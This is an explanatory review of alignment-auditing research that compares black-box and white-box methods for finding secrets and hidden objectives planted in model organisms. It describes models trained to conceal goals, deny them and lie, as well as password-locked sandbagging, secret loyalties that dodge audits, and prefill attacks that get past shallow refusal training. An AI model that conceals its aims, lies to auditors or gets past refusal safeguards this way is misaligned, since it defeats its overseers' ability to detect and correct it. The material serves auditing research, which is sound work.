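# Black-box baselines on model organisms, and whether they transfer to capable concealers

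## Auditing models that were trained to keep a secret

An alignment audit checks an AI system for aims or habits that its developers did not intend and that ordinary testing may miss. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic ran one on its Claude Opus 4 model before release. In some auditing methods, the auditor only writes text and reads how the language model continues it. Other methods examine the numbers that the model computes while producing its output. It is hard to tell which methods work well, because no one knows in advance what there is to find in an ordinary model. When auditors find nothing, they cannot tell whether there was nothing to find or they missed it.

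A **model organism** is a language model that researchers deliberately train to have a known problem, so that they can test methods for finding it. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for other species. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) argues that a model that deceives very well will also get past tests for deception, so research has to start with models that were deliberately made deceptive. The paper also describes degrees of realism. At the lowest, explicit training or prompting produces the behaviour, which shows only that a model is capable of it. At the highest, the behaviour emerges even though the developers designed the training to discourage it. The models used most often to compare auditing methods are near the bottom of this scale.

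Audit results also depend on how well training instilled the hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviours, and reported that every one showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check, fixed in advance, to 13 AuditBench models. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and its rate had to exceed that of an unmodified model by a margin whose lower confidence bound was above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. If an auditor fails on a model that hardly shows its behaviour, the failure is no evidence against the auditing method. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not remove the quirks that their base model already had, so an auditor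 can report a real problem and get no credit for it.

### Planting a behaviour and hiding it

Researchers make most model organisms by fine-tuning a finished chat model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. Two kinds of text are common.

**Transcript distillation** is fine-tuning on conversations that demonstrate the target behaviour. For each behaviour in AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had another language model play PRISM-4, a fictitious assistant with that behaviour, and collected 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it. They mixed in 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the trained model would otherwise act normally.

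**Synthetic document fine-tuning** is fine-tuning on invented documents that describe the behaviour. AuditBench used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which evaluators had observed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. The model is trained without demonstrations, and it adopts the behaviour when a prompt tells it that it is PRISM-4. In preliminary experiments, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that documents which merely discuss a model's tendency to game its training can increase or decrease that tendency. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that the technique often, though not always, gives a model what they count as genuine belief in the facts described.

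Documents used for fine-tuning give the model many sentences that state its secret explicitly, whereas transcripts give it examples of behavior.

Either way, the resulting model will often describe its behaviour to anyone who asks, which makes it a poor test. Researchers therefore add **training against confession**, which teaches a model organism not to admit its secret when questioned. In AuditBench, an automated pipeline first generated prompts that drew out confessions, and another language model rewrote the answers to remove anything that revealed the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers, and others with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. On prompts held back from training, the models trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation confessed less often. Models first trained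 on documents still confessed more readily than those first trained on transcripts. Models trained to keep a secret therefore differ a good deal in how well they keep it.

### What an auditor may have access to

A chat model is a text predictor. Software wraps each message in markers that indicate who is speaking, and the model continues the text. An auditor who can bypass that software has more ways to test the model than an ordinary customer does.

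| Level of access | What the auditor can do | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Give standing instructions, send messages, hold a conversation | Black-box |
| Prefills | Write the opening words of the model's answer | Black-box |
| The user's turn | Have the model write the user's next message | Black-box |
| Raw text completion | Have the model continue plain text with no speaker markers | Black-box |
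| Token probabilities | See how likely the model rates each possible next word or word fragment | Black-box, at the border |
| Activations | Read or change the numbers in the model's middle layers | White-box |
| Weights | Inspect the model's stored parameters, or train it further | White-box |
| Training data | Search the texts that shaped the model | Neither |

A **black-box method** uses only text put into the model and text sampled from it, while a **white-box method** reads or changes the model's activations or weights. Token probabilities are not text, but an auditor could estimate them by sampling many times from the same prompt, so they fit better with black-box methods.

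The black-box category is broader than its name suggests, and much of the later argument depends on the techniques in its middle rows. In a **prefill**, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) asked a model for its secret and began its reply with "My secret is:". **User persona sampling** has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The idea is that training tied secrecy to the assistant's role, so the model may not keep the secret when it writes as someone else. **Text completion** has the model continue raw text with no chat formatting, and therefore no assistant role. Cywiński and colleagues count such techniques as black-box because they only put tokens in and take tokens out, but note that standard access doesn't allow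 sampling from a half-written user turn. A black-box method that wins a comparison may therefore have used access that an outside auditor lacks.

An auditor can also be an **investigator agent**, a language model that audits another model with a given set of tools and reports its guesses. Bricken and colleagues point out that an agent can repeat the same audit from scratch as often as researchers like, whereas human auditors cannot once they have learned the answer. Researchers can then measure what a single tool adds by running the agent many times with it and many times without it.

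### Tools that read activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or word fragment). The reason to examine activations is that if a model uses a secret to shape its answers, something in the computation must carry the secret, whether or not the answers mention it.

The **logit lens** shows which words a model would predict from the activations in a middle layer. It applies the conversion that normally turns only the last layer into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. A word that is prominent in a middle layer but absent from the output may have been suppressed.

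A **sparse autoencoder** is a trained network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers or a language model describe each feature by looking at the passages where it is most active. Cywiński and colleagues ranked features by their average strength on the prompt multiplied by log(1/*d*), where *d* is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. They did this to rank common features lower, since some are active nearly everywhere.

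An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, scaled to match the oracle's own activations, and add a question, such as whether a statement is true. They trained the oracle on about a million examples: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words before or after a passage. None of the training activations came from a model fine-tuned to keep a secret, so the oracle has to generalise to find one.

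A **linear probe** is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as deception. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares the result with a threshold. The weights come from labelled examples, so building a probe requires known cases of the property.

Auditors with white-box access can also intervene on the model. They can add a chosen direction to its activations to push it towards honesty, or add random noise in the hope of disrupting whatever it learned about concealment.

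### The auditing game of 2025

The usual set-up for these comparisons goes back to an experiment that Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic. One group trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams, separated from the first by a strict information barrier, tried to find out what was wrong with the model (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025).

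The objective concerned reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training to score a chatbot's answers. The researchers made up 52 errors that such graders might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the five they had held back. The only thing the 52 exploits have in common is that the documents describe each as earning a high score, so the researchers inferred that the model had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from graders. At first the model freely admitted this aim, so they trained it not to, partly by teaching it that graders penalize such admissions.

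Each team began with an open-ended investigation. The organisers then disclosed one of the 52 behaviours and asked the teams to identify its root cause and list any other behaviours with the same cause. The teams chatted with the model and listed its odd behaviours, asked it to rate its personality, tried prefills, and examined sparse autoencoder features. One prefill opened a pretend private scratchpad for the model to note what it should avoid mentioning, and the model's continuation sometimes referred to reward models.

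Three of the four teams succeeded, all by finding a small set of documents about reward-model errors in the training data. Once a team had found these, it could read the full list of errors there or ask the model for it. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and traced one of them to the documents.

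Anthropic then matched this apparent success for white-box methods without using the model, through an ordinary search of the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence. The sparse autoencoder did better on a different problem. When the query was a chocolate omelette recipe, the search returned only more recipes, but the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

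The organisers gave the teams differing access to the model and the data, and the team without the training data failed. The game is therefore a weak comparison of black-box and white-box methods, because Anthropic attributes the difference in outcome to access to the training data, which belongs to neither category. Anthropic also advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and doubts that one small part of a real model's data would explain its faults. Bricken and colleagues later gave investigator agents the same task. A single agent solved it 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and pooling the findings of many agents raised that to 42%. The researchers too found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were the key to winning.

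### Leaks and capable concealers

A **leak** is any appearance of the secret or hidden behaviour in text outside the context where it was meant to appear. The game's model leaks when it writes a user's message that brings up reward-model errors, but not when it puts chocolate in an omelette, because its makers meant the planted behaviour to appear there. A confession is one sort of leak, but a model can also leak the secret in text that doesn't answer a question.

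The **leak rate** is the share of samples, drawn in a stated way, that contain a leak. It depends heavily on how the samples are drawn. Marks and colleagues found information about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples from the original model when it wrote the user's turn, and in 11.4% when it continued a passage that described the assistant from the outside. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They rebuilt the model on the openly available Llama 3.3 70B and, after training it against confession, measured rates near zero with both techniques.

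Even the lower leak rate, 1.2%, is a serious weakness in a secret. If samples are independent, an auditor who draws 100 at that rate has about a 70% chance of seeing at least one leak. At 11.4%, 20 samples give about a 91% chance. The auditor still has to recognise the leak among everything else the model writes, but drawing samples takes little compute.

A **capable concealer** is a model that keeps its secret across prompts, roles and formats, including ones it was not trained on. The untrained cases are the hardest, because training against confession covers only the kinds of questioning its designers thought of. A model can pass all of those and still reveal the secret in a format they didn't include. Auditors worry about capable concealers because a model with a real incentive to hide something might be one.

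On the model organisms built so far, methods that use only text now often perform best. Cywiński and colleagues got their best results from prefills and related techniques, and the investigator agent that Sheshadri and colleagues built for AuditBench did best with black-box tools. Researchers disagree about what this shows. Some argue that models fine-tuned to keep a secret reveal it in their text in ways that a capable concealer would not, so the comparisons mostly measure how poorly the test models hide their secrets, and researchers need better test models before they draw conclusions about methods. Others give the results more weight. They argue that a tool that reads activations has to outperform simpler text-only methods on some actual model, and that until models hide secrets better than these do, such a tool adds nothing that an auditor could not get by sampling text.

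## The case that black-box methods win because current test models leak

A comparison of auditing tools measures what each tool adds to what an auditor can already learn from the model's replies. If a well-chosen prompt gets the model to state its secret, even a good tool that reads activations can add nothing. Its low score then doesn't show how it would do on a model that doesn't reveal its secret. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, introduces the term "elicitation confounder" for this problem and attributes it partly to test designs that don't limit how many questions the auditor may ask.

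Researchers who explain the results this way add a claim about causes: a secret stays within reach in any situation that the training data missed. It could then escape in five ways:

- The training mostly changes how an answer begins, so a prefill gets past it.
- The model associates secrecy with the assistant's role and drops it in another role.
- Training text resurfaces when a prompt resembles it.
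- The planted behaviour appears without its trigger.
- A reader can tell from the transcript that the model is being deceptive.

The evidence for these varies a good deal in strength.

### Three models with something to hide

The results that this argument most needs to explain are those of Cywiński and colleagues, who trained three kinds of secret-keeping model.

The Taboo model plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about one English word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never says it. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model had to infer it from hints in 300 conversations.

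Each request to the Secret Side Constraint model comes with a second instruction written in Base64, an encoding most people cannot read. The model follows this instruction, for instance to reply in Polish or in the style of a telegram, and refuses to reveal or decode it.

The User Gender model answers as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked how much iron the user needs, the female-user version gives the recommended amount for women.

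The researchers added 150 to 5,000 examples per model in which the assistant deflects questions about the secret. To check that the models had learned their secrets, they tested them on tasks that require the secret. The trained models scored about as well as an untrained model given the secret in its prompt.

The auditor was a smaller language model than the one it audited, because people overseeing advanced AI may have to rely on weaker models. It was told what kind of secret to look for. In each trial it saw one exchange with the audited model, plus anything the tool under test provided. It had one guess at the Taboo word and one at the user's gender, where chance gives 50%. For the hidden instruction it had five guesses. GPT-4 rated how close each guess was in meaning to the actual instruction, and only the best rating counted, so the percentages for the hidden-instruction model are average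 similarity scores, not shares of correct answers.

The exchanges came from two sets of prompts. Standard prompts are ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint or for advice on posture, and the reply alone may reveal the secret. Direct prompts try to make the model reveal its secret, for example by claiming that the game has crashed and the developers need the secret word for a bug report. On the direct set, the auditor could also generate a new reply with a black-box technique such as a prefill.

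| What the auditor saw besides the exchange | Taboo, standard | Taboo, direct | Side constraint, standard | Side constraint, direct | Gender, standard | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.1 | 1.1 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| Words from the logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 18.5 | 21.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |
| Words most similar to the activations | 85.1 | 2.8 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
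| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | 62.4 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 26.3 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| A reply to an assistant prefill | – | 4.3 | – | 95.9 | – | 95.5 |
| A message sampled from the user's turn | – | 7.2 | – | 96.8 | – | 97.7 |

Prefills and user persona sampling scored above 95% on two of the three models. In both, the auditor writes the opening words of the text that the model completes. For user persona sampling, that text is the user's turn, which began with a phrase such as "You bet correctly. My gender is:". Black-box techniques that didn't let the auditor do this did poorly. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant giving away secrets, scored 56.1% on the User Gender model, where sparse autoencoder descriptions scored 87.0%. So black-box methods won here only when the auditor could write part of the model's output.

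The wording of the prefill also mattered for the User Gender model, where ten prefills had success rates from 45% to 88% on separate validation data. The researchers kept the best one, which they could identify because they knew the secret. An auditor who didn't know the secret couldn't do this. Wording made little difference for the Side Constraint model, where all ten prefills scored 98% or more.

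### Why Taboo held out

Cywiński and colleagues found that prefills failed on the Taboo model because it named the wrong word, often "secret". The model rarely refused to continue a sentence such as "What I'm hiding is:", and it occasionally gave the right word in another language. The researchers tried asking for the word in 20 languages. The model still refused when asked this way without a prefill, but adding the prefill greatly raised the success rate.

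They hypothesize that fine-tuning had strongly suppressed one token, the English word "gold". The prefill removed the refusal and the change of language avoided the suppressed token, so each got past only one of the model's two barriers and neither worked alone. Both barriers were narrow, and the concept remained available to the model. If the hypothesis is right, the Taboo model had learned to avoid one string of letters rather than to conceal an idea, which is roughly the leak argument's claim about these models in general.

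### Why the white-box tools scored lower

Cywiński and colleagues attribute the weaker white-box results on direct prompts to the model's refusals. The model has to use the concept of gold to hint at it, but not to say that it can't reveal the word, so its activations during a refusal may contain nothing for a tool to find. They add that this applies especially to Taboo.

Their figures suggest it applies almost only to Taboo. There the logit lens fell from 84.0% on standard prompts to 4.1% on direct ones. On the other two models, the white-box tools did about as well on both sets, and often slightly better on the direct one. The difference is probably due to where the researchers read the activations. For Taboo, they read them at the markers that open the assistant's turn, just before the model refuses. For the Side Constraint model they read them at the encoded instruction, and for User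 Gender at words like "my" in the user's question, which the model has to process whatever it answers. The white-box tools lost on these two models because prefills scored almost perfectly, which is the elicitation confounder.

An auditor with access to activations can also read them when the model isn't refusing. Asking the Taboo model for a hint makes it represent its secret word internally, and applying the logit lens at that point doubles the auditor's success rate.

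Flaws in a test model can favour either black-box or white-box methods. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models without mixing in unrelated chat data, and the secret affected the activations so strongly that white-box tools looked unrealistically good. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how readable a behaviour is from activations also depends on the training method, even when the behaviour is equally strong.

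Cywiński and colleagues list several limits of their study. They audited the models using only single exchanges, but a person or a capable model could probably uncover these secrets in a longer conversation, so it is hard to show that anyone needs special techniques. They tried only some of the known methods. They trained each secret into a model with a single round of supervised fine-tuning, and a secret that arose during a long training process might be spread more widely through the model and be harder for their methods to find. They also leave open whether black-box methods would still work on models that keep secrets more robustly.

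### Denials that reach only the opening words

The evidence that a prefill skips most of what training changed comes from research on refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their versions from before safety training. They measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. Nearly all of the difference was in the first few tokens.

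A little probability shows why training can stop there. Let *x* be the request, *h* a harmful answer and *h*₁ its first token. Then

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*h*₁ | *x*) × P(rest of *h* | *x*, *h*₁).

Training can make the left side tiny by shrinking only the first factor on the right. The second factor may stay close to 1, and only that factor matters once an auditor has written *h*₁ for the model. Qi and colleagues explain why ordinary training doesn't reduce the second factor. People who write example answers do not start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway. In reinforcement learning, where the model practises on its own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised for it.

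The researchers tested this in both directions. The Llama 2 model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The safety-trained version almost never gave harmful answers unless the researchers supplied the start of one. Supplying five tokens raised the rate to 42.1%, and supplying 40 raised it to 57.0%.

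These results concern refusals of dangerous requests, so applying them to secret-keeping is an inference. It is a reasonable one because training against confession has the same form: the example answer to a question denies everything from its first word. If the inference holds, we would expect the near-perfect prefill scores seen on two of the three models. Taboo fits less well because its training also suppressed a particular word deeper in the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the refusal pattern as a known feature of current models, so it is not limited to those from 2024.

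Shallow training is also fairly easy to fix. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 256 examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. They also included ordinary instructions in the training data so that the model would stay useful. Prefill attacks then worked between 2.8% and 4.5% of the time.

### Secrecy that belongs to the assistant

User persona sampling, which exploits secrecy tied to the assistant's role, was the best technique on all three of Cywiński and colleagues' models. But the auditor also wrote the start of the user's message, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the change of role and how much from this prefill. In the User Gender model, the user would naturally state their own gender, and the refusals in the training data did not cover that case.

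Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) provide a second piece of evidence in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to do maths badly unless a password appeared in the prompt, then had it write the user's next message after a solution. The simulated user said the solution was wrong after 77% of wrong solutions, but also after 40% of correct ones. If half of the solutions are wrong, an objection therefore raises the probability of an error only from 50% to about 66%.

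The same researchers tried to train an additional "honest-only" persona into models that otherwise lied. Some lying carried over into the honest persona, and honesty training in that persona also made the ordinary assistant more honest. If dispositions spread between roles like this, a developer might be able to stop the leak fairly easily by training a model to keep its secret in several roles. The open replication of the auditing-game model, which had near-zero leak rates, also suggests this.

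### Formats that bring the training text back

A language model continues a text the way similar texts continued in its training, so a prompt formatted like the training material should lead the model to reproduce that material. Consistent with this, the auditing-game model, which was trained partly on documents, leaked about ten times as often in continued prose as in the user's turn.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in an earlier study of 20 Taboo models, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. A prefill like "My secret word is" produced the right word in 2.0% of attempts when placed at the start of a conversation and in 57.5% when placed after three turns of the guessing game. The second prompt looked much more like the models' training conversations, which had three to five turns.

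However, the prefilled model may have partly guessed the word from its own hints, since the conversation contains several after three turns. When the researchers gave hints to a different language model with no access to the secret, it named the word at least once in ten attempts for 95% of the Taboo models. The document-style leak in the auditing game is therefore better evidence that formats make models reproduce training text.

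### Behaviour without its trigger

Some model organisms are meant to misbehave only when a certain phrase or situation appears, but fine-tuning does not always confine the behaviour to those cases. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The model gave harmful answers 90.9% of the time with the trigger and 7.6% without it, compared with 1.5% before the fine-tuning. The same method raised a Gemma model's rate without the trigger only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so the size of this leak depends on the model.

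In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) recommend always measuring how often a model shows its behaviour on matched prompts with the trigger removed, as well as on triggering prompts. A high rate on triggering prompts alone could come from a model that responds to its trigger or from one that has learned to misbehave everywhere. They also compared which of five properties 11 earlier projects had reported about their models. All 11 reported the rate of the target behaviour, and three, including AuditBench and the auditing game, reported none of the other four. Those concerned the model's knowledge, its quality as a chatbot, and whether its reasoning and activations still looked natural.

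### Deception that a reader can spot

The last and broadest proposed leak is that a model may lie in a way that a careful reader can detect, even if it never mentions the secret. The main evidence is Anthropic's 2025 study, which used five settings where a Claude model makes statements that it appears to know are false. Two used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released, under pressure from the prompt. In the other three, researchers had fine-tuned the model to hide its ability at maths, an encoded instruction, or the hidden objective from the auditing game. None of the detection methods could use examples of the particular lies they were meant to detect.

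Simple methods did best. Further training on general examples of honesty, unrelated to the five settings, raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. To detect lies, the researchers showed a model one of its own transcripts and asked whether it contained anything false, which gave an average AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Honesty training and prompting raised the AUROC to 0.88. Steering the activations towards honesty gave 0.54, and the researchers dropped linear probes after poor early results.

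The judge in these tests was the same model that had lied, and it knew things an outside reader would not, such as how to decode the hidden instruction. The 0.82 therefore doesn't establish that an outside reader could see the lies in the text. It does show that a model trained to lie when asked about its secret will often still identify the lie when given the separate job of checking a transcript. That resembles the leak between roles more than it resembles a guilty tone. The researchers also tried adding the model's written reasoning to the transcript in three settings, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge. This raised AUROC only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.96, from 0.80 to 0.84 and from 0.64 to 0.66. The gains would probably have been larger if the models had been planning their lies in writing.

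Later work both supports and complicates the idea. Anthropic reported in 2026 that larger models were generally better at detecting lies, and that a larger model with a good prompt sometimes beat a detector trained for the purpose. But Cooney, Africa and Irving point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. They surveyed seven families of model organisms and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the models believed something other than what they said. If a model believes what it says, a detector that finds no lie has made no mistake, and researchers cannot count the result for or against it.

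Wang, Treutlein and colleagues take their results as some evidence that consistent lying across many contexts may not arise by default, but they say they did not seriously try to build a model that would lie consistently. They also don't think their results count against white-box tools in general. In one setting, they built a lie detector with perfect accuracy from a single sparse autoencoder feature that seemed to represent the correct multiple-choice answer.

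### How many samples an auditor needs

Even rare leaks can decide a comparison. If each sample independently leaks with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak in *n* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Leak rate | Chance of at least one leak in 500 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 39.4% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 4.9% | about 30,000 |
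| 0.001% | 0.5% | about 300,000 |

With 500 samples, an auditor will almost certainly see a leak at the top of the table and almost certainly miss it at the bottom, even though the method is the same in every row. A comparison on models that leak 1% of the time will therefore show that sampling works, but it won't show that the same number of samples will probably miss a leak at 0.001%.

The formula assumes that samples are independent, but real samples often aren't. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred always produces a leak and the other 99 never do. The average leak rate is 1%, but 500 samples from a single prompt have only a 1% chance of including a leak, and 100 samples from each of five prompts have a 4.9% chance. At temperature zero, where a model always gives its most likely answer, repeating a prompt adds no information. An auditor should therefore vary the prompts, though it is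 difficult to vary them in useful ways without some idea of the secret.

The 20 Taboo models in the earlier study show how large the error can be. In the prefill test after three turns of play, 57.5% of all attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, ten at that rate would extract the word from practically every model (99.98%). In the study, ten attempts extracted the word from 70% of the models and failed every time on the other 30%. The average success rate hid these complete failures because the successes were concentrated in some models.

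The auditor also has to notice the leak. When the modified Llama 2 gives a harmful answer without its trigger, the answer looks like any other harmful answer, and the unmodified model gave some too. In 50 samples, the modified model would give at least one harmful answer about 98% of the time, and the original about 53% of the time. A single harmful answer is therefore weak evidence that the model was modified, so the auditor has to compare rates, ideally against a clean copy of the model.

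Rare leaks make this worse. The lie detectors in Anthropic's study flagged around 5% of ordinary chat answers in most settings, some of them for genuine mistakes. If an auditor's filter flags 5% of harmless samples and catches every leak, about one flag in six is a real leak when 1% of samples leak. When only 0.001% leak, the auditor has to read about 5,000 flagged samples for each real leak.

### Whether all models leak

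The main objection is that language models in general may leak. Qi and colleagues showed the effect of prefills on ordinary chat models, released by companies that wanted them to refuse reliably. In two of the five settings in Anthropic's study, the model was a commercial product with no extra training. The explanation for shallow training also applies whenever training rewards a model for its usual answers and never puts it in unusual positions, not only to model organisms. If the models that people need to audit leak in the same ways, a test model that leaks is realistic, and the success of black-box methods on it is a fair result.

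Those who blame the testbeds can agree that black-box methods work on today's chat models and still deny that the result carries over to a capable concealer. Their best evidence is that some leaks took little training to close. A few hundred examples cut the success of prefill attacks by more than a factor of ten. A leak that so little training can close depends on what a developer happened to include in the training data, so it would be unwise to rely on it in a model that anyone had a reason to make more secretive. Sheshadri and colleagues reason the same way about confessions, arguing that models which confess freely are a poor approximation of concealed misalignment.

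Some test models are much harder to catch. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models with a secret loyalty to a particular principal, which they act on only under a narrow condition. Five fixed black-box techniques detected the loyalty 0% of the time in every trained model, even when the auditors knew the condition. Detection rose modestly when they also knew who the principal was. This shows that not every test model leaks strongly, but it doesn't show that white-box methods would have succeeded, which the argument also requires.

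The argument leads to a testable prediction that black-box methods should lose more accuracy than white-box ones as a model leaks less. Of the three models Cywiński and colleagues studied, Taboo under direct questioning comes closest to this case, and both kinds of method initially scored below 10% on it. Karvonen and colleagues later reached 21% with an activation oracle, against 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. This fits the prediction, but a prefill combined with a question in another language also recovered the secret word, without access to activations.

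## The case that internals are unneeded until models hide better

An auditor with two weeks to check a model has to decide which tools to use. If a prefill gets the model to state its secret, the audit has succeeded, even if a better concealer would have resisted. A tool that reads activations is then worth the extra effort only if it finds something the prefill missed. People who reason this way can accept that current test models leak, because they think the models in use today leak too and that auditors should use what works on the models they have.

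### What a tool adds

The standard behind this view is **marginal value**: a method is worth what it adds to the cheapest methods an auditor would use anyway. Let S(*B*) be the share of hidden behaviours that an auditor finds with a basic set of methods *B*, and S(*B* + *T*) the share the auditor finds after adding tool *T*. The marginal value of the tool is

S(*B* + *T*) − S(*B*).

Suppose that sampling text finds 58% of hidden behaviours, and that a tool that reads activations finds 40% on its own. The tool adds nothing if text sampling already finds all the same behaviours, and 40 percentage points if it finds none of them. The tool's own success rate is therefore not enough to determine whether it is worth having.

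White-box tools also cost more, since someone has to train a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle before an auditor can use one.

Samuel Marks, who helped run the auditing game, wants to organise the field around this standard. His *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025) proposes that auditing researchers build tools that raise an investigator agent's success rate on a standard set of test models. Richard Ngo objected in the comments that major scientific advances rarely solve problems specified in advance, and that a bad measure of progress is worse than none. Marks agreed about bad measures but answered that solving a problem no one else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. Given their disagreement, a tool's low marginal value in audits counts against using it for auditing, but not against research that uses it to learn how language models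 work.

The other half of the case is that it is hard for a model to hide a secret when it faces unfamiliar inputs. The auditor chooses the questions after training has finished and needs to recognise only one leak in the answers. A model that acts on its secret must also produce text that reflects it at least some of the time. The near-perfect prefill scores on two of Cywiński and colleagues' three models are consistent with this argument. Commenting on Marks's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly remarked that current systems are unreliable at concealing secret aims, which makes testing their behaviour very powerful.

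### The AuditBench comparison

AuditBench applies the marginal-value standard to more models and tools than the earlier comparisons did. Its 56 models combine 14 behaviours with two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training against confession. Some behaviours are conspicuous, such as flattering the user or becoming more excitable as a conversation goes on. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or slipping messages about AI welfare into output that appears to be meant for training data.

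Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions the audited model until it has written 25,000 tokens of its own, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judges whether any guess is right. In all thirteen set-ups, the agent can chat with the audited model and give it standing instructions, and in twelve it also has one extra tool. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model in each set-up, or 896 audits per set-up.

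The white-box tools included the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle. Two more tools steered the model by adding a direction to its activations. The researchers computed the direction for honesty steering from the difference between an honest and a dishonest response, and the other direction by comparing prefills that tend to draw out confessions with bland ones. The agent could also read the results of Petri, an automated auditor that turns short instructions into long test conversations.

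The three best tools added **scaffolding**, which here means a second language model that generates inputs. The investigator makes one request, with an optional hint. The second model then writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, the tool runs them all on the audited model, and the investigator receives every input and output. For prefills, each input consists of standing instructions, a question and the opening words of an answer.

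| What the agent had besides plain chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefills, user persona sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefills | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Special black-box access helped only when it came with scaffolding. Scaffolding probably helps for the same reason that varied prompts help in general. With it, a single request produces up to 100 samples from different starting points, while an agent working by hand tries a few.

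These figures differ from those in the launch announcement of March 2026, where Sheshadri and colleagues put plain chat at about 37%. The difference probably comes from an error they later found in the training data for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), the stronger form of training against confession. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer, and models trained on them sometimes finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. In a targeted test of the worst-affected model, a classifier flagged this in 66.3% of answers before the data was corrected and 0.6% afterwards, and the remaining flags were false alarms. The researchers retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The error mattered especially for this comparison, because a model that writes user messages unasked gives a plain chat user part of what user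 persona sampling provides.

### Why plain chat does so well

A success rate of 35.5% looks high for models trained not to confess. A commenter in the online discussion of AuditBench asked the researchers about this and relayed three reasons. The training works on many behaviours but fails completely on others, which raises the average success rate. An audit counts as a success if any one of ten guesses is right. And it is hard to train a model to keep hiding a behaviour when it is given new kinds of input or prefills.

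The first reason is that the training targets what a model admits, so a model can learn never to admit that it flatters people and still flatter everyone it talks to. The agent reliably identified flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion by chatting with the models, because they showed these behaviors in ordinary answers. It found the model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. It found the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64, but Petri's longer conversations raised that to 41.

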